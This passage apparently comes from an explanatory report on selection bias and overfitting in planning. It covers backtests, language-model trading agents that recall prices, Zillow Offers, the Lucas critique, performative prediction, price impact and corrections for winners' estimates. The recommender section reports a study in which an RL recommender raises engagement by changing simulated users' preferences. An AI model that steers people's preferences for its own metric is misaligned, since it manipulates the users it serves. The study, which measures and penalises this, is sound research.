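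Longer backtests help because the noise in a measured Sharpe ratio shrinks with the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, the best of 1,000 worthless strategies has an average Sharpe ratio of 1.46, compared with 3.26 for one year. Bailey and colleagues use this relationship to calculate a minimum backtest length. To keep the best strategy's expected ratio down to 1 when all are worthless, a firm needs 5 years of data if it tries 45 strategies, about 11 years for 1,000 and about 24 for a million.

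The formula overstates the problem for strategies that share most of their errors, such as a rule based on 50-day and 100-day averages and one based on 51-day and 101-day averages. To correct for this, a firm would have to estimate the effective number of independent strategies from the correlations between its backtests.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a test that allows for the number of strategies tried and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The test starts with a benchmark, the Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (gmarti, 2018) calculates this benchmark by multiplying the expression above by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. A search over very different strategies therefore has a higher benchmark than a search over minor variations.

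The deflated ratio is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the benchmark would have scored lower than the chosen one did:

Z⁻¹[(R − B) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × R + (kurtosis − 1) × R²/4)]

R is the chosen strategy's estimated ratio, B is the benchmark ratio and T is the number of returns. Both ratios are measured per period, not per year. Z⁻¹, the inverse of Z, turns a value back into a probability. Negative skewness (rare large losses) and high kurtosis (frequent extreme returns) usually lower the result because they make the estimate less reliable.

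Suppose the best backtest has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years of normally distributed daily returns, and the trials' Sharpe ratios vary as much as those of worthless strategies would. If the firm tried ten strategies, the benchmark is 0.70 and the deflated ratio is 99.8%. If it tried 1,000, the benchmark is 1.46 and the deflated ratio is 89%, below the usual 95% threshold. If the returns also had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, as for a strategy that earns steady small gains and occasionally loses heavily, the deflated ratio for 1,000 strategies would be 85%.

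A deflated Sharpe ratio of 89% doesn't mean there is an 11% chance that the result was luck. The best of 1,000 independent worthless strategies would reach a Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years only about 0.4% of the time. The deflated ratio is a stricter test because it checks whether the strategy's true ratio exceeds 1.46. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 would also be valuable, so a firm that relies on the test may reject good strategies as well as lucky ones.

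The test also depends on an honest count of the strategies tried, and Bailey and colleagues observe that analysts rarely report one. A firm that tests 1,000 strategies but reports only ten would raise its deflated ratio from 89% to 99.8% without changing the strategy.

### How strategies perform after the backtest

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, examined 888 trading algorithms written by users of Quantopian, an online platform. They compared each algorithm's backtest with its performance on at least six months of market data from after it was finished. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio. The more backtests a user had run, the further the later results fell short of the backtest.

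The first finding is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. Over six months, luck alone gives the annualised Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4, so even someone who knew every algorithm's true quality could predict only a small part of the variation. The second finding is stronger evidence, because noise in the later results wouldn't make the shortfall grow with the number of backtests. Wiecki and colleagues also found that a machine-learning model using many features of the backtest, such as its volatility and largest loss, explained 17% of the variation in later results on algorithms it hadn't seen.

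Professional strategies show a similar decline. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a study by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez of about 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live use, and the most complex strategies had the largest declines.

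Other traders could also cause these declines by discovering the same opportunity and removing it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used publication dates to separate this effect from selection. They collected 97 company characteristics that published research had linked to later share returns. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that the research favoured and selling short the opposite fifth. They then compared returns during the years the original study covered, the gap before publication (56 months on average) and the years after publication.

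| Period | Average monthly return | Decline after adjusting for differences between predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 0.58% | |
| After the study's data, before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

If a predictor worked only by luck, its return should vanish as soon as the study's data end. The 26% decline therefore estimates the effect of selection, and McLean and Pontiff consider it an upper limit because some traders read drafts before publication. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the published research. Trading volume in the affected shares rose after publication. Returns declined more where the shares were cheap to trade, as we would expect if investors were acting on the research.

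Returns declined most for the predictors that had looked best in the original studies. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would traders pursuing the most profitable opportunities first. The average predictor kept about three-quarters of its return until publication, so the published findings were not mostly flukes. Even so, some predictors may have kept their full return while others had never worked.

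### Language models that may remember the prices

Developers now give language models news and prices and ask them to trade. A model trained on text up to 2024 may have read what happened to a share in 2022, so in a backtest it may remember the outcome it is asked to forecast. This *leakage* inflates the backtest even when the agent is the first one the developer tries and was not selected from a larger group.

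Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that language models could recall exact values of economic and financial figures from before their training cutoff. Telling a model to ignore later information didn't prevent this, and models could often identify a company even after the researchers hid its name. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reported that trading agents' impressive returns disappeared when the agents were tested on data from after the model's cutoff. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) found a similar decline in standard models but not in models trained only on text from before the test period.

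Researchers can also inflate an agent's results by testing it on shares of companies that are already known to have done well. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) notes that earlier tests of these agents covered short periods and a few well-known shares, which left room for this bias. In its own tests, which covered two decades and more than 100 shares, the advantages reported earlier shrank considerably. The agents were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell. Leakage can't easily explain this result, since most of the test period came before the models' cutoffs and remembered prices should have helped.

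Testing agents on new data prevents leakage, but picking the best performer still favours lucky agents. *StockBench* (2025) ran agents on share prices from March to June 2025 and found that most struggled to beat buying and holding the shares. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 language models for 50 days in live markets and found that models with high scores on a popular chatbot ranking didn't necessarily trade better. These periods are too short to identify a good trader. If 21 agents with no skill had independent results over 50 trading days, the best would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4 on average. Real agents often hold the same shares, which reduces how much luck we should expect in the best result, but a developer who picked the top agent would still expect it to do worse than it did in the test.

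### Zillow Offers

The property company Zillow began buying homes from their owners in 2018 to renovate and resell. Its Zillow Offers service used a model to estimate what each home would sell for several months later, and made the owner an offer based on that estimate. In November 2021, Zillow announced it was closing the service. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter alone, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive.

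A company that offers whatever its model estimates a home is worth is exposed to selection by sellers. Suppose every home in a town is worth $300,000 to its owner, and the company's estimates are equally likely to be $20,000 too high or too low. The estimates are unbiased, but only owners offered $320,000 will accept, so the company overpays by $20,000 for every home it buys. This differs from the optimiser's curse, in which the planner makes the selection.

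The effect is smaller if owners will accept less in return for a quick sale. If they would give up $15,000 for convenience, and the estimates were off by only $10,000, owners would accept both the high and the low offers, and the company would pay the right amount on average. The company can also lower every offer, but it would then buy fewer homes.

Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru studied companies of this type in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (2020), before Zillow closed its service. They found that the companies concentrated on places where homes sold quickly and automated valuations were accurate, and that they resold homes for about 5% more than they paid. They argue that a fast automated offer misses features the owner knows about, such as noise or a poor layout, so owners of overvalued homes are more likely to accept. Their evidence makes it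 plausible that selection by sellers contributed to Zillow's losses, but doesn't show by how much.

Zillow blamed forecasting. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said in the announcement that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company told shareholders that its forecasts had been too high at some times and too low at others. Selection by sellers only makes a buyer overpay, so it can't explain the periods when homes sold for more than predicted. Misjudging the direction of the whole market can, and buying more homes doesn't average out that error, because it affects all of them at once.

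Operating problems added to the losses. In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year because it couldn't renovate and resell homes fast enough. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Delays added costs and left the company exposed to price changes for longer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zillow had also raised its offers that year to buy more homes, which would have led it to overpay even with a perfect model.

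The results of Opendoor, a larger rival, suggest that a home-buying company could avoid Zillow's losses in 2021 but not the general risk. Opendoor bought more homes than Zillow in the third quarter and still reported a gross profit. A year later, after the housing market weakened, it wrote down its homes by $573 million in a single quarter.

Zillow reported its total loss without dividing it among these causes. The later sale prices of homes whose owners rejected its offers could help separate them. If Zillow overestimated the value of those homes by as much as the ones it bought, a market-wide forecasting error would be the main cause, but if it overestimated only the homes it bought, selection by sellers would be the better explanation.

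## What if users or markets change in response to the plan?

A learned model can be exactly right about behaviour under the old policy and wrong about behaviour under a new one, because people respond to the change. Suppose a music service usually runs four ads an hour but occasionally varies the number, and its model has learned from those sessions exactly how listeners respond to any number of ads. If the service then runs ten an hour in every session, listeners learn to ignore them, and each ad earns less than the model predicts.

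More data from the old policy would not correct this error. The service could add "ads this listener usually hears" to the state, but under the old policy that number was always four, so the data would contain no evidence about its effect.

### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when they used statistical models to compare government policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such comparisons are invalid however well a model fits the past, because people's decisions depend on the policies they expect. The true relation changes when the policy does, so the argument, as he stressed, doesn't rest on estimation error.

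One of his examples concerns inflation. When a firm sees the price of its product rise, it can't tell at once whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. It therefore produces more whenever inflation is higher than it expected. Suppose that:

output above normal (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While firms expect 2% inflation, an economist will find that 6% inflation goes with output 2% above normal. A government that relies on this relationship and keeps inflation at 6% will get the extra output only until firms expect 6%. Output then returns to normal, but inflation stays at 6%.

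Reactions can also make a policy's effect larger than predicted. If firms expect a tax credit for investment to end soon, they hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas considered a credit that lasts one year on average and returns after an average of five years. He calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard forecast, which treated the credit as permanent.

Lucas accepted that economists could forecast a few quarters ahead by refitting their models often, but he denied that this success was evidence about the effects of a new policy. He proposed instead to estimate how behaviour depends on the policy rule, which he thought possible only when people understand the rule. His critique shows that a relation can change when policy changes, but not by how much. Keynesian economists, for example, questioned whether people's reactions to policy explained the rise in both inflation and unemployment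 in the 1970s.

### Stable points and best points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formulates the problem generally for machine learning by treating the distribution of the data as a function of the deployed model. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

The ad example shows what follows from this. Suppose the service's earnings per listener-hour, in cents, are:

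earnings = ads × (12 − s × usual ads) − ½ × ads²

The first term is the revenue from ads. The value of each ad falls by s cents for every ad an hour that listeners usually hear. If s is 0.5 and listeners usually hear four ads an hour, each ad is worth 10 cents. The second term is the loss from annoyed listeners who stop listening.

| Ads an hour | Earnings predicted from the old data | Earnings once listeners adjust |
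|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 | 36 |
| 8 | 48 | 32 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |

The planner chooses ten ads. It expects 50 cents and ends up with 20, which is less than the service earned before.

The *best point* is the policy that earns the most once people have reacted to it, in this case six ads. A *stable point* is a policy that a model still rates as best after being fitted to data collected under that policy, in this case eight ads. When listeners usually hear eight ads, each ad is worth 8 cents, and at that value eight ads earn the most. Retraining the model on data from those listeners therefore gives the service no reason to change, although six ads would earn 4 cents more.

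### When does retraining settle down?

For listeners who make each ad worth v cents, the best number of ads is v. Each round of retraining therefore sets:

next number of ads = 12 − s × current number

With s = 0.5, the service goes from 4 ads to 10, 7, 8.5 and 7.75, and converges on 8. With s = 1.5, it goes from 4 to 6, 3, 7.5, 0.75 and 10.9. It then alternates between 0 and 12 forever, since it can't run fewer than zero ads.

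Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

sensitivity < curvature / smoothness

Sensitivity limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters move by one unit. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, and smoothness limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. In the ad example, curvature and smoothness are both 1 and sensitivity is s, so the condition is s < 1. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases in which the failure of a single assumption keeps retraining from ever settling. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, also states that retraining is not guaranteed to settle unless all the assumptions hold.

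Sometimes no single stable point exists. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that an online learning algorithm can still reach stability, however people react, if its average regret shrinks to zero. The stable solution is then a mixture of models. In this example, a system that predicts ½ half the time and slightly less the other half gets equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on those outcomes.

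### Policies that change the transition model

In reinforcement learning, a new policy can change the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) proved in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* that retraining converges to a stable policy if both change smoothly with the policy and the planner adds a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions.

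The required penalty weight can be so large that reward has almost no effect on the planner's choice of policy. With ten states, an effective horizon of ten, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and fixed transition probabilities, the formula requires a weight of about 76,000, although no policy can earn more than 10. Doubling the horizon multiplies the required weight by 16.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents a method that aims for the best policy instead of a stable one. The method tests slightly different policies, each in the environment that policy produces, and uses the differences in results to decide how to change the policy. In the ad example, the service would try 7.9 and 8.1 ads, waiting for listeners to adjust each time. It would earn 32.4 cents with 7.9 ads and 31.6 cents with 8.1, which shows that it should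 run fewer ads, whereas retraining would keep it at eight. The method finds a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, but the proof requires that the environment react smoothly to changes in policy and, again, that the penalty be large relative to those reactions.

Mixtures help less here than in prediction. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a mixture of policies can always reach *local* stability, meaning that, to a first approximation, no small adjustment looks better. *Global* stability requires that no other policy would earn more in the environments the mixture produces. Mandal constructed a case where a mixture is exactly locally stable but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If reactions can change the transition probabilities only within a limited range, the shortfall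 is limited too. But no algorithm that learns only from its own runs can always remove it, and the part that may remain grows with that range and the effective horizon.

The result also assumes that the environment responds to whichever policy the system draws for an episode, not to the mixture as a whole. This assumption would be wrong for listeners who form habits over many sessions.

A model refitted to data from its own policy can still converge to the truth. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes a favourable case in which this happens because the real environment is fixed, the model can represent it exactly and every policy covers all the states. The policy then affects only how often the system sees each transition. The robots that learned from their own failed grasps are closer to this case, because a box doesn't behave differently when the robot changes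 its policy.

### A trade that consumes its own profit

When a firm buys shares, it pushes the price up. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) defines *price impact* as the average price change that follows an order. For large orders, which firms split into many small ones, impact follows a square-root law:

price change / daily volatility = c × √(order size / daily volume)

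*The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls this one of the most robust regularities found in the past 30 years. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated c at 0.69 for Apple shares.

Suppose a share costs $100, its daily volatility is 2% and investors trade 10 million shares a day. A firm's model correctly forecasts that the price will be $100.40 tomorrow if the firm doesn't trade. If c is 0.69, buying 1% of the daily volume raises the price by about 14 cents by the end of the order. Because the price climbs gradually, the firm pays on average only two-thirds of that rise, or about 9 cents a share above $100. The table is based on the generous assumption that the firm can sell everything at $100.40 with no further impact.

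| Shares bought | Profit predicted without impact | Cost of impact | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $40,000 | $9,200 | $30,800 |
| 400,000 | $160,000 | $73,600 | $86,400 |
| 900,000 | $360,000 | $248,400 | $111,600 |
| 1,600,000 | $640,000 | $588,800 | $51,200 |
| 2,500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,150,000 | −$150,000 |

A planner that ignores market impact would always choose the largest order. The most profitable order is about 840,000 shares, and even at that size impact removes two-thirds of the predicted profit.

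Price impact is a fairly regular reaction, so a firm can add the square-root law to its model, but it's uncertain how large the correction should be. Vasaikar had to reconstruct large orders from anonymous trades, and correcting for bias halved c to 0.34, which would make the best order about four times as large. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports that researchers don't agree on what causes the law, which makes it harder to know when it might fail. Other reactions are less regular, such as the way investors eroded published return predictors.

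### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender can increase engagement by finding what people like or by changing what they like. Suppose a listener with varied tastes finishes 60% of the songs a service picks, while fans of chart music finish 90%. Over 20 sessions of ten songs, serving the listener's existing tastes yields 120 finished songs. If the service instead plays chart music, and the listener finishes 40% of it for five sessions and 90% once their taste has changed, the total is 155. A planner that optimises only the next session would serve the existing tastes, but one that optimises all 20 would play chart music.

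Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated users whose preferences drift towards what they expect to see. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. The researchers compared a short-sighted policy with one trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. They scored the items users chose against users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

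| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Both long-term policies trained directly on the simulated users, so errors in a learned model can't explain the results. The unpenalised policy actually got the most engagement, partly by changing what users found engaging. A more accurate user model would not remove the incentive to change users' preferences, and could help a planner do so.

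The penalised policy was trained to maximise the sum of all three scores, which partly explains its better results in the last two columns. Training with the penalty also worked when the user model was learned from past choices. Without the penalty, a policy trained in that model had a predicted total of 7.17 and a true total of 3.36. With the penalty, the figures were 15.15 and 15.52. The penalty may therefore have limited how much the policy exploited the model's errors, as well as how much it changed users' preferences.

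Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment that rewards manipulation, and they note that nobody has yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders have.

People also disagree about which preferences should count. If only current preferences count, any change a system makes to them is justified. Counting only initial preferences gives a service no credit for helping someone discover that they love jazz, and gives it a reason to keep tastes fixed. "Natural" preferences allow for change, but random recommendations also influence people, and they only roughly approximate what a user would prefer after considering everything available. Adding the three scores hedges between these views, but choosing the weights requires a judgement about what is good for people. More data can't settle that judgement, because the standards give different answers even when every preference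 is known.

### Which remedies still work?

Robust planning still works if the set of plausible models includes the reactions. Suppose the ad service knows that each ad is worth 10 cents to it when listeners usually hear four, but knows only that this value falls by between 0 and 1.5 cents for each further ad. The max-min choice is to stay at four, the one policy whose effect on listeners is already known. This guarantees 32 cents but gives up the 4 more cents that six ads would bring. If the set covered only the statistical error in the 10-cent figure, the planner would still choose about ten ads. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) combines robust optimisation with performative prediction.

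Small policy changes limit the damage when reactions are gradual. Moving from four ads to five has a predicted value of 37.5 cents and a true value of 35, so the disappointment is 2.5 cents, compared with 30 for moving straight to ten. But small steps guided by a refitted model still lead to the stable point of eight. To stop at six, the service has to compare what it actually earned after each step. Small steps also don't protect against sudden reactions, and Lucas warned that some policy changes alter behaviour immediately.

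Live experiments can measure how users or markets react, but only if they are long and large enough to provoke a reaction. A one-day test of ten ads would earn the predicted 50 cents, because listeners would still be used to four. We would also learn little about the impact of an order for a million shares from a test order of a few hundred.

Shrinkage fitted to old data fails when users or markets respond to the plan, because it corrects only for noise in the old measurements. If the service has measured the 10-cent value almost perfectly, shrinkage leaves it almost unchanged. Penalties based on disagreement between models also fail, because models fitted to plentiful data from the old policy will agree.

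A company could instead compare its past predictions with what happened long after each launch. The gap would include the effects of typical reactions as well as luck. However, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the more aggressively a system exploits past patterns, the faster other people and systems adapt. They support this mainly with theory and examples. If they are right, a correction based on earlier, milder plans will be too small for a planner that searches harder.

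## How can a plan's value be checked before it is used?

The estimate used to choose a plan can't also show what the plan is worth, because errors in the estimate influenced the choice. Repeating the calculation on the same data reproduces those errors. A new estimate of the plan from new data also has errors, but they didn't influence the choice, so they average zero.

### Splitting the data

*Sample splitting* provides such an estimate without collecting more data. The planner randomly splits its records into two parts, chooses a plan using the first, and estimates that plan's value using the second. The double estimator in value learning works the same way.

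Holding back half of the data to check a plan's value makes the choice of plan worse on average. Andrews and colleagues measured this loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, a 1980s trial that offered training and job placement to American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The simulated planner picked the site where the programme seemed to raise earnings most. When it picked with half of the data instead of all of it, the true effect at the chosen site was $514 lower on average, a loss of more than 26%. The estimate of the plan's value is also noisier, because it uses only the other half of the data. A planner that then chooses again with all the data will usually find a better plan, but it no longer has a fair estimate of that plan's value.

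Splitting the data only addresses the error from selecting among noisy estimates. Both parts describe the same situations and users under the old policy, so the second part can't reveal errors about situations missing from both, or reactions that nobody has had yet.

### Reusing a test set

A test set gives a fair estimate of a plan's value only if it played no part in choosing the plan. If a team tests 20 equally good policies on the same held-out data and keeps the one that scores best, that score will, on average, be up to 1.9 standard errors too high.

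The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a policy in turn and keeps each one that raises the test score. None of the changes has any effect, but the measured effect of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The final policy will appear to have gained about 0.8 points. The test data still determined which policy the team ended up with, even though the team never compared 20 finished policies.

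A team can avoid overfitting to its test data by holding back a final test set and using it only once. It can also adjust its results for the number of versions it tried, as the deflated Sharpe ratio does. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* recommends choosing a single policy before the test, partly to avoid the same problem.

### Reweighting old records

Held-out records show what happened under the old policy, but the new policy would have acted differently. *Inverse propensity weighting* (IPW) gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy would take more often:

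estimated value = average of (weight × outcome)

weight = probability of the recorded action under the new policy / its probability under the old policy

Suppose a music service chose at random between familiar songs (80% of the time) and new ones (20%), and a proposed policy would reverse these shares.

| Type of song | Plays | Finished | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted finishes |
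|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 480 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 120 |
| New | 200 | 140 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 560 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | | | | 680 |

Listeners finished 62% of songs under the old policy, and the estimate for the new one is 68%. The same formula works when the probabilities differ between listeners. The estimate is unbiased if the service knows the old policy's probabilities, if every action the new policy might take had some chance of appearing in the records, and if nobody used these outcomes to choose the new policy.

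The weights make the estimate noisier. 82% of the new policy's estimated value comes from 140 finished plays, each counted four times. The estimated gain of 6 percentage points has a standard error of 3.9, so it could easily be luck. A policy that raised the share of new songs to only 30% would have weights of 0.875 and 1.5. Its estimated gain would be 1 point, with a standard error of 0.65. If the old policy had played new songs 1% of the time, a policy that always played them would need a weight of 100.

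Plans with many steps are even harder to check, because the weights multiply across steps. In the earlier example of 500 random ten-song sessions, a session that matches a fixed plan gets a weight of 1,024 and every other session gets zero. Most plans match no session.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines the weights with a model's predictions:

estimated value = average of [predicted outcome under the new policy + weight × (outcome − predicted outcome for the recorded action)]

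Suppose a model predicts that listeners will finish 50% of familiar songs and 95% of new ones. The new policy plays 20% familiar songs and 80% new ones, so the model values it at 86%. In the records, the model's predictions were 10 points too low for familiar songs and 25 points too high for new ones. Weighted by the same mix, the corrections average −18 points, which lowers the estimate to 68%.

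The method gets its name because it is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. Accurate predictions also reduce the noise, because the weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole outcomes. If the model had correctly predicted 60% and 70%, the standard error of the 6-point gain would fall from 3.9 to 2.2 points, and the gain would be statistically significant. But neither method accounts for listeners changing their habits as they get used to the new policy, because every outcome comes from people who were used to the old one.

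### Correcting the winner's estimate

Andrews and colleagues use all the data to choose the winning option and then to correct its estimate. An option wins only if its estimate is higher than the runner-up's. If the errors are normal and independent, the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The corrected estimate is the true value at which a winner's estimate would exceed the observed estimate half the time.

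For a winner with an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 1, this has the following effect.

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 |

The correction to a winning option's estimated value can be very large if the option won narrowly, but is close to zero if it won clearly. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) explains that once we know an option won, passing the cut-off is no longer evidence that its true value is high. An estimate just above the cut-off is consistent with a wide range of low true values, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the confidence interval can be infinitely long.

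Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method. It starts with a wide but finite interval, based on the largest error that any of the options is likely to have, and then applies the correction within that interval. The full correction guarantees that a 95% interval is right at least 95% of the time among the datasets in which a particular option wins, while the hybrid guarantees this only across all datasets taken together.

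The JOBSTART trial shows why this is useful. At the San Jose site, the programme raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, but when the government tried to copy it at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. Selection among noisy estimates can't explain the failure to repeat the result, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites in the original trial that correcting for selection changed its estimate by at most $3. San Jose's close links with local employers are one of several other possible explanations. Selection was still worth checking, because in simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the winning site was typically almost $2,000 too high, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. The original report gave no standard errors for the individual sites, so the researchers had to estimate them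 from its other results, but their conclusion survived fairly large changes to these estimates.

The correction mattered more in a second application, selecting neighbourhoods where children from poorer families later had higher incomes. The table gives averages across 50 American urban areas. The advantage is measured in percentiles of adult income, relative to the typical neighbourhood of a family with a housing voucher.

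| Method | Estimated advantage | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Full correction | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Andrews and colleagues also tested empirical Bayes with a normal prior in simulations of this problem. It reduced the overestimate but didn't remove it. Its intervals contained the true value from 1% to a little over 80% of the time, depending on the area. They did worse on average where the true values were further from a normal distribution.

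Another approach adds some randomness to the choice, so that a narrow lead doesn't completely decide it. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that their version chooses almost as well as taking the top options and gives shorter intervals than existing methods.

All these corrections require a manageable list of options and a good description of the errors in their estimated values, but a planner searching 10^89 playlists has neither. The corrections also do little to improve the choice itself, since they make the estimate for a poor plan more accurate without replacing it with a better plan.

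### Choosing a policy that a test can confirm

A new policy can be a real improvement and still fail its test if the estimate of its gain is too noisy. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin account for this test when designing a policy. For each candidate, they predict the gain over the existing policy and the *z-score*, which is the gain divided by the standard error of its IPW estimate. A gain usually counts as confirmed if the z-score is above 1.96. They make these predictions from training data, without using the test outcomes.

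Suppose a service gives a new feature to a random half of 200 listeners. The feature is worth 1 unit to each listener. The estimated effect has a standard deviation of 5 for each of the 100 listeners who behave steadily, and 20 for each of the 100 who behave erratically.

| New policy | Total gain over the old policy | Standard error | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for everyone | 100 | 103 | 0.97 |
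| Steady listeners always, erratic listeners half the time | 50 | 25 | 2.00 |
| Steady listeners always, erratic listeners 53% of the time | 53 | 26 | 2.06 |

Giving the feature to everyone gains the most, but has only a 16% chance of passing the test. The last policy has a 54% chance, but gives up almost half of the gain. It is more likely to pass because it leaves the erratic listeners almost as they were. A listener whose probabilities don't change has a weight of 1 and adds no noise to the estimated gain, so this policy removes most of the erratic listeners' noise from the comparison.

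This is why the most confirmable policy stays close to the existing one. At first, moving further in the best direction increases the gain and the standard error in the same proportion, so the z-score doesn't change. In the music example, the two policies' z-scores, 1/0.65 and 6/3.9, are both about 1.5. Eventually, the policy will always or never choose a particular action for some person, and it can't move any further for them. More gain then requires larger changes for people whose outcomes are noisier or who benefit less, so the z-score falls. In a varied population, this may happen before most people's probabilities have moved much.

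The three researchers tested their method on a *megastudy*, a very large experiment with many treatments, in which about 680,000 patients of a pharmacy chain received either one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or no message. They fitted a model to 474,667 patients and tested policies on another 203,429. The model predicted that sending each patient the message most effective for them would raise vaccinations by 20%. In the test, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. Only about 4.5% of the test patients, or roughly 9,000, would be expected to have received the message this policy would have chosen for them.

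A policy from the new method had a similar estimated increase of about 3.5%, significant at the 95% level. It still chose a single message for almost half of the patients, but picked at random among several for the rest. A more cautious policy had half the estimated increase, significant at the 99% level. The model greatly overestimated these policies too, so the method made the gains easier to confirm but did not make the forecasts accurate. The paper seems to have singled out the two policies by their test results, and if so, their significance is somewhat overstated.

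In a simulation of refugee resettlement, the model predicted large employment gains from matching people to places, even in a version where the match had no effect. The held-out test correctly showed no significant gain for any policy in that version. In a version where the match had a small effect, the policy with the highest predicted gain failed the test, while some more cautious policies passed.

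### Adding up the winners of live experiments

Online services usually test a change by showing it to a random group of users. This gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of any one change, but if a company launches only the changes that did well and adds up their measured gains, the total will be too high.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes. Their true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the experiments. The company launches the roughly 83 changes whose estimated effects exceed 1.96. Their measured gains total about 216, but their true gains total about 108.

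For a change with true effect a and standard error σ, which the company launches if the estimate exceeds k, the average amount added to the overstatement is:

σ × φ((k − a)/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The company has to add up this amount over all 1,000 changes, including those it didn't launch, because each had some chance of passing by luck. It doesn't know the true effects, but it can use the estimates instead. In the example, this gives an overstatement of about 121 and a corrected total of 95, which is slightly too low but far closer to the true total than the uncorrected 216. Lee and Shen (2018) address how to estimate this bias in the total effect of launched features in *Winner's Curse*.

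Shrinkage is an alternative. *Overcoming the winners curse* proves that shrinkage removes the bias for launched features if the company's prior is right. In the example, shrinkage halves every estimate, which gives the correct total of 108. *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse” arising from selection*, a reply to a question about Airbnb's experiments, also recommends shrinkage, using a hierarchical model.

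Running more experiments doesn't solve the problem, because each new winner tends to be overestimated too. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias can persist even with infinitely many experiments. The bias can also lead a company to pick the wrong rule for deciding what to launch, since a rule that exploits chance correlations may look good on past experiments but do badly on future ones.

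A company can avoid the sum by withholding every launched change from a small random group of users and comparing that group with everyone else. If it keeps the group long enough, the comparison also includes users' gradual reactions to the changes.

### Searching a world model for failures

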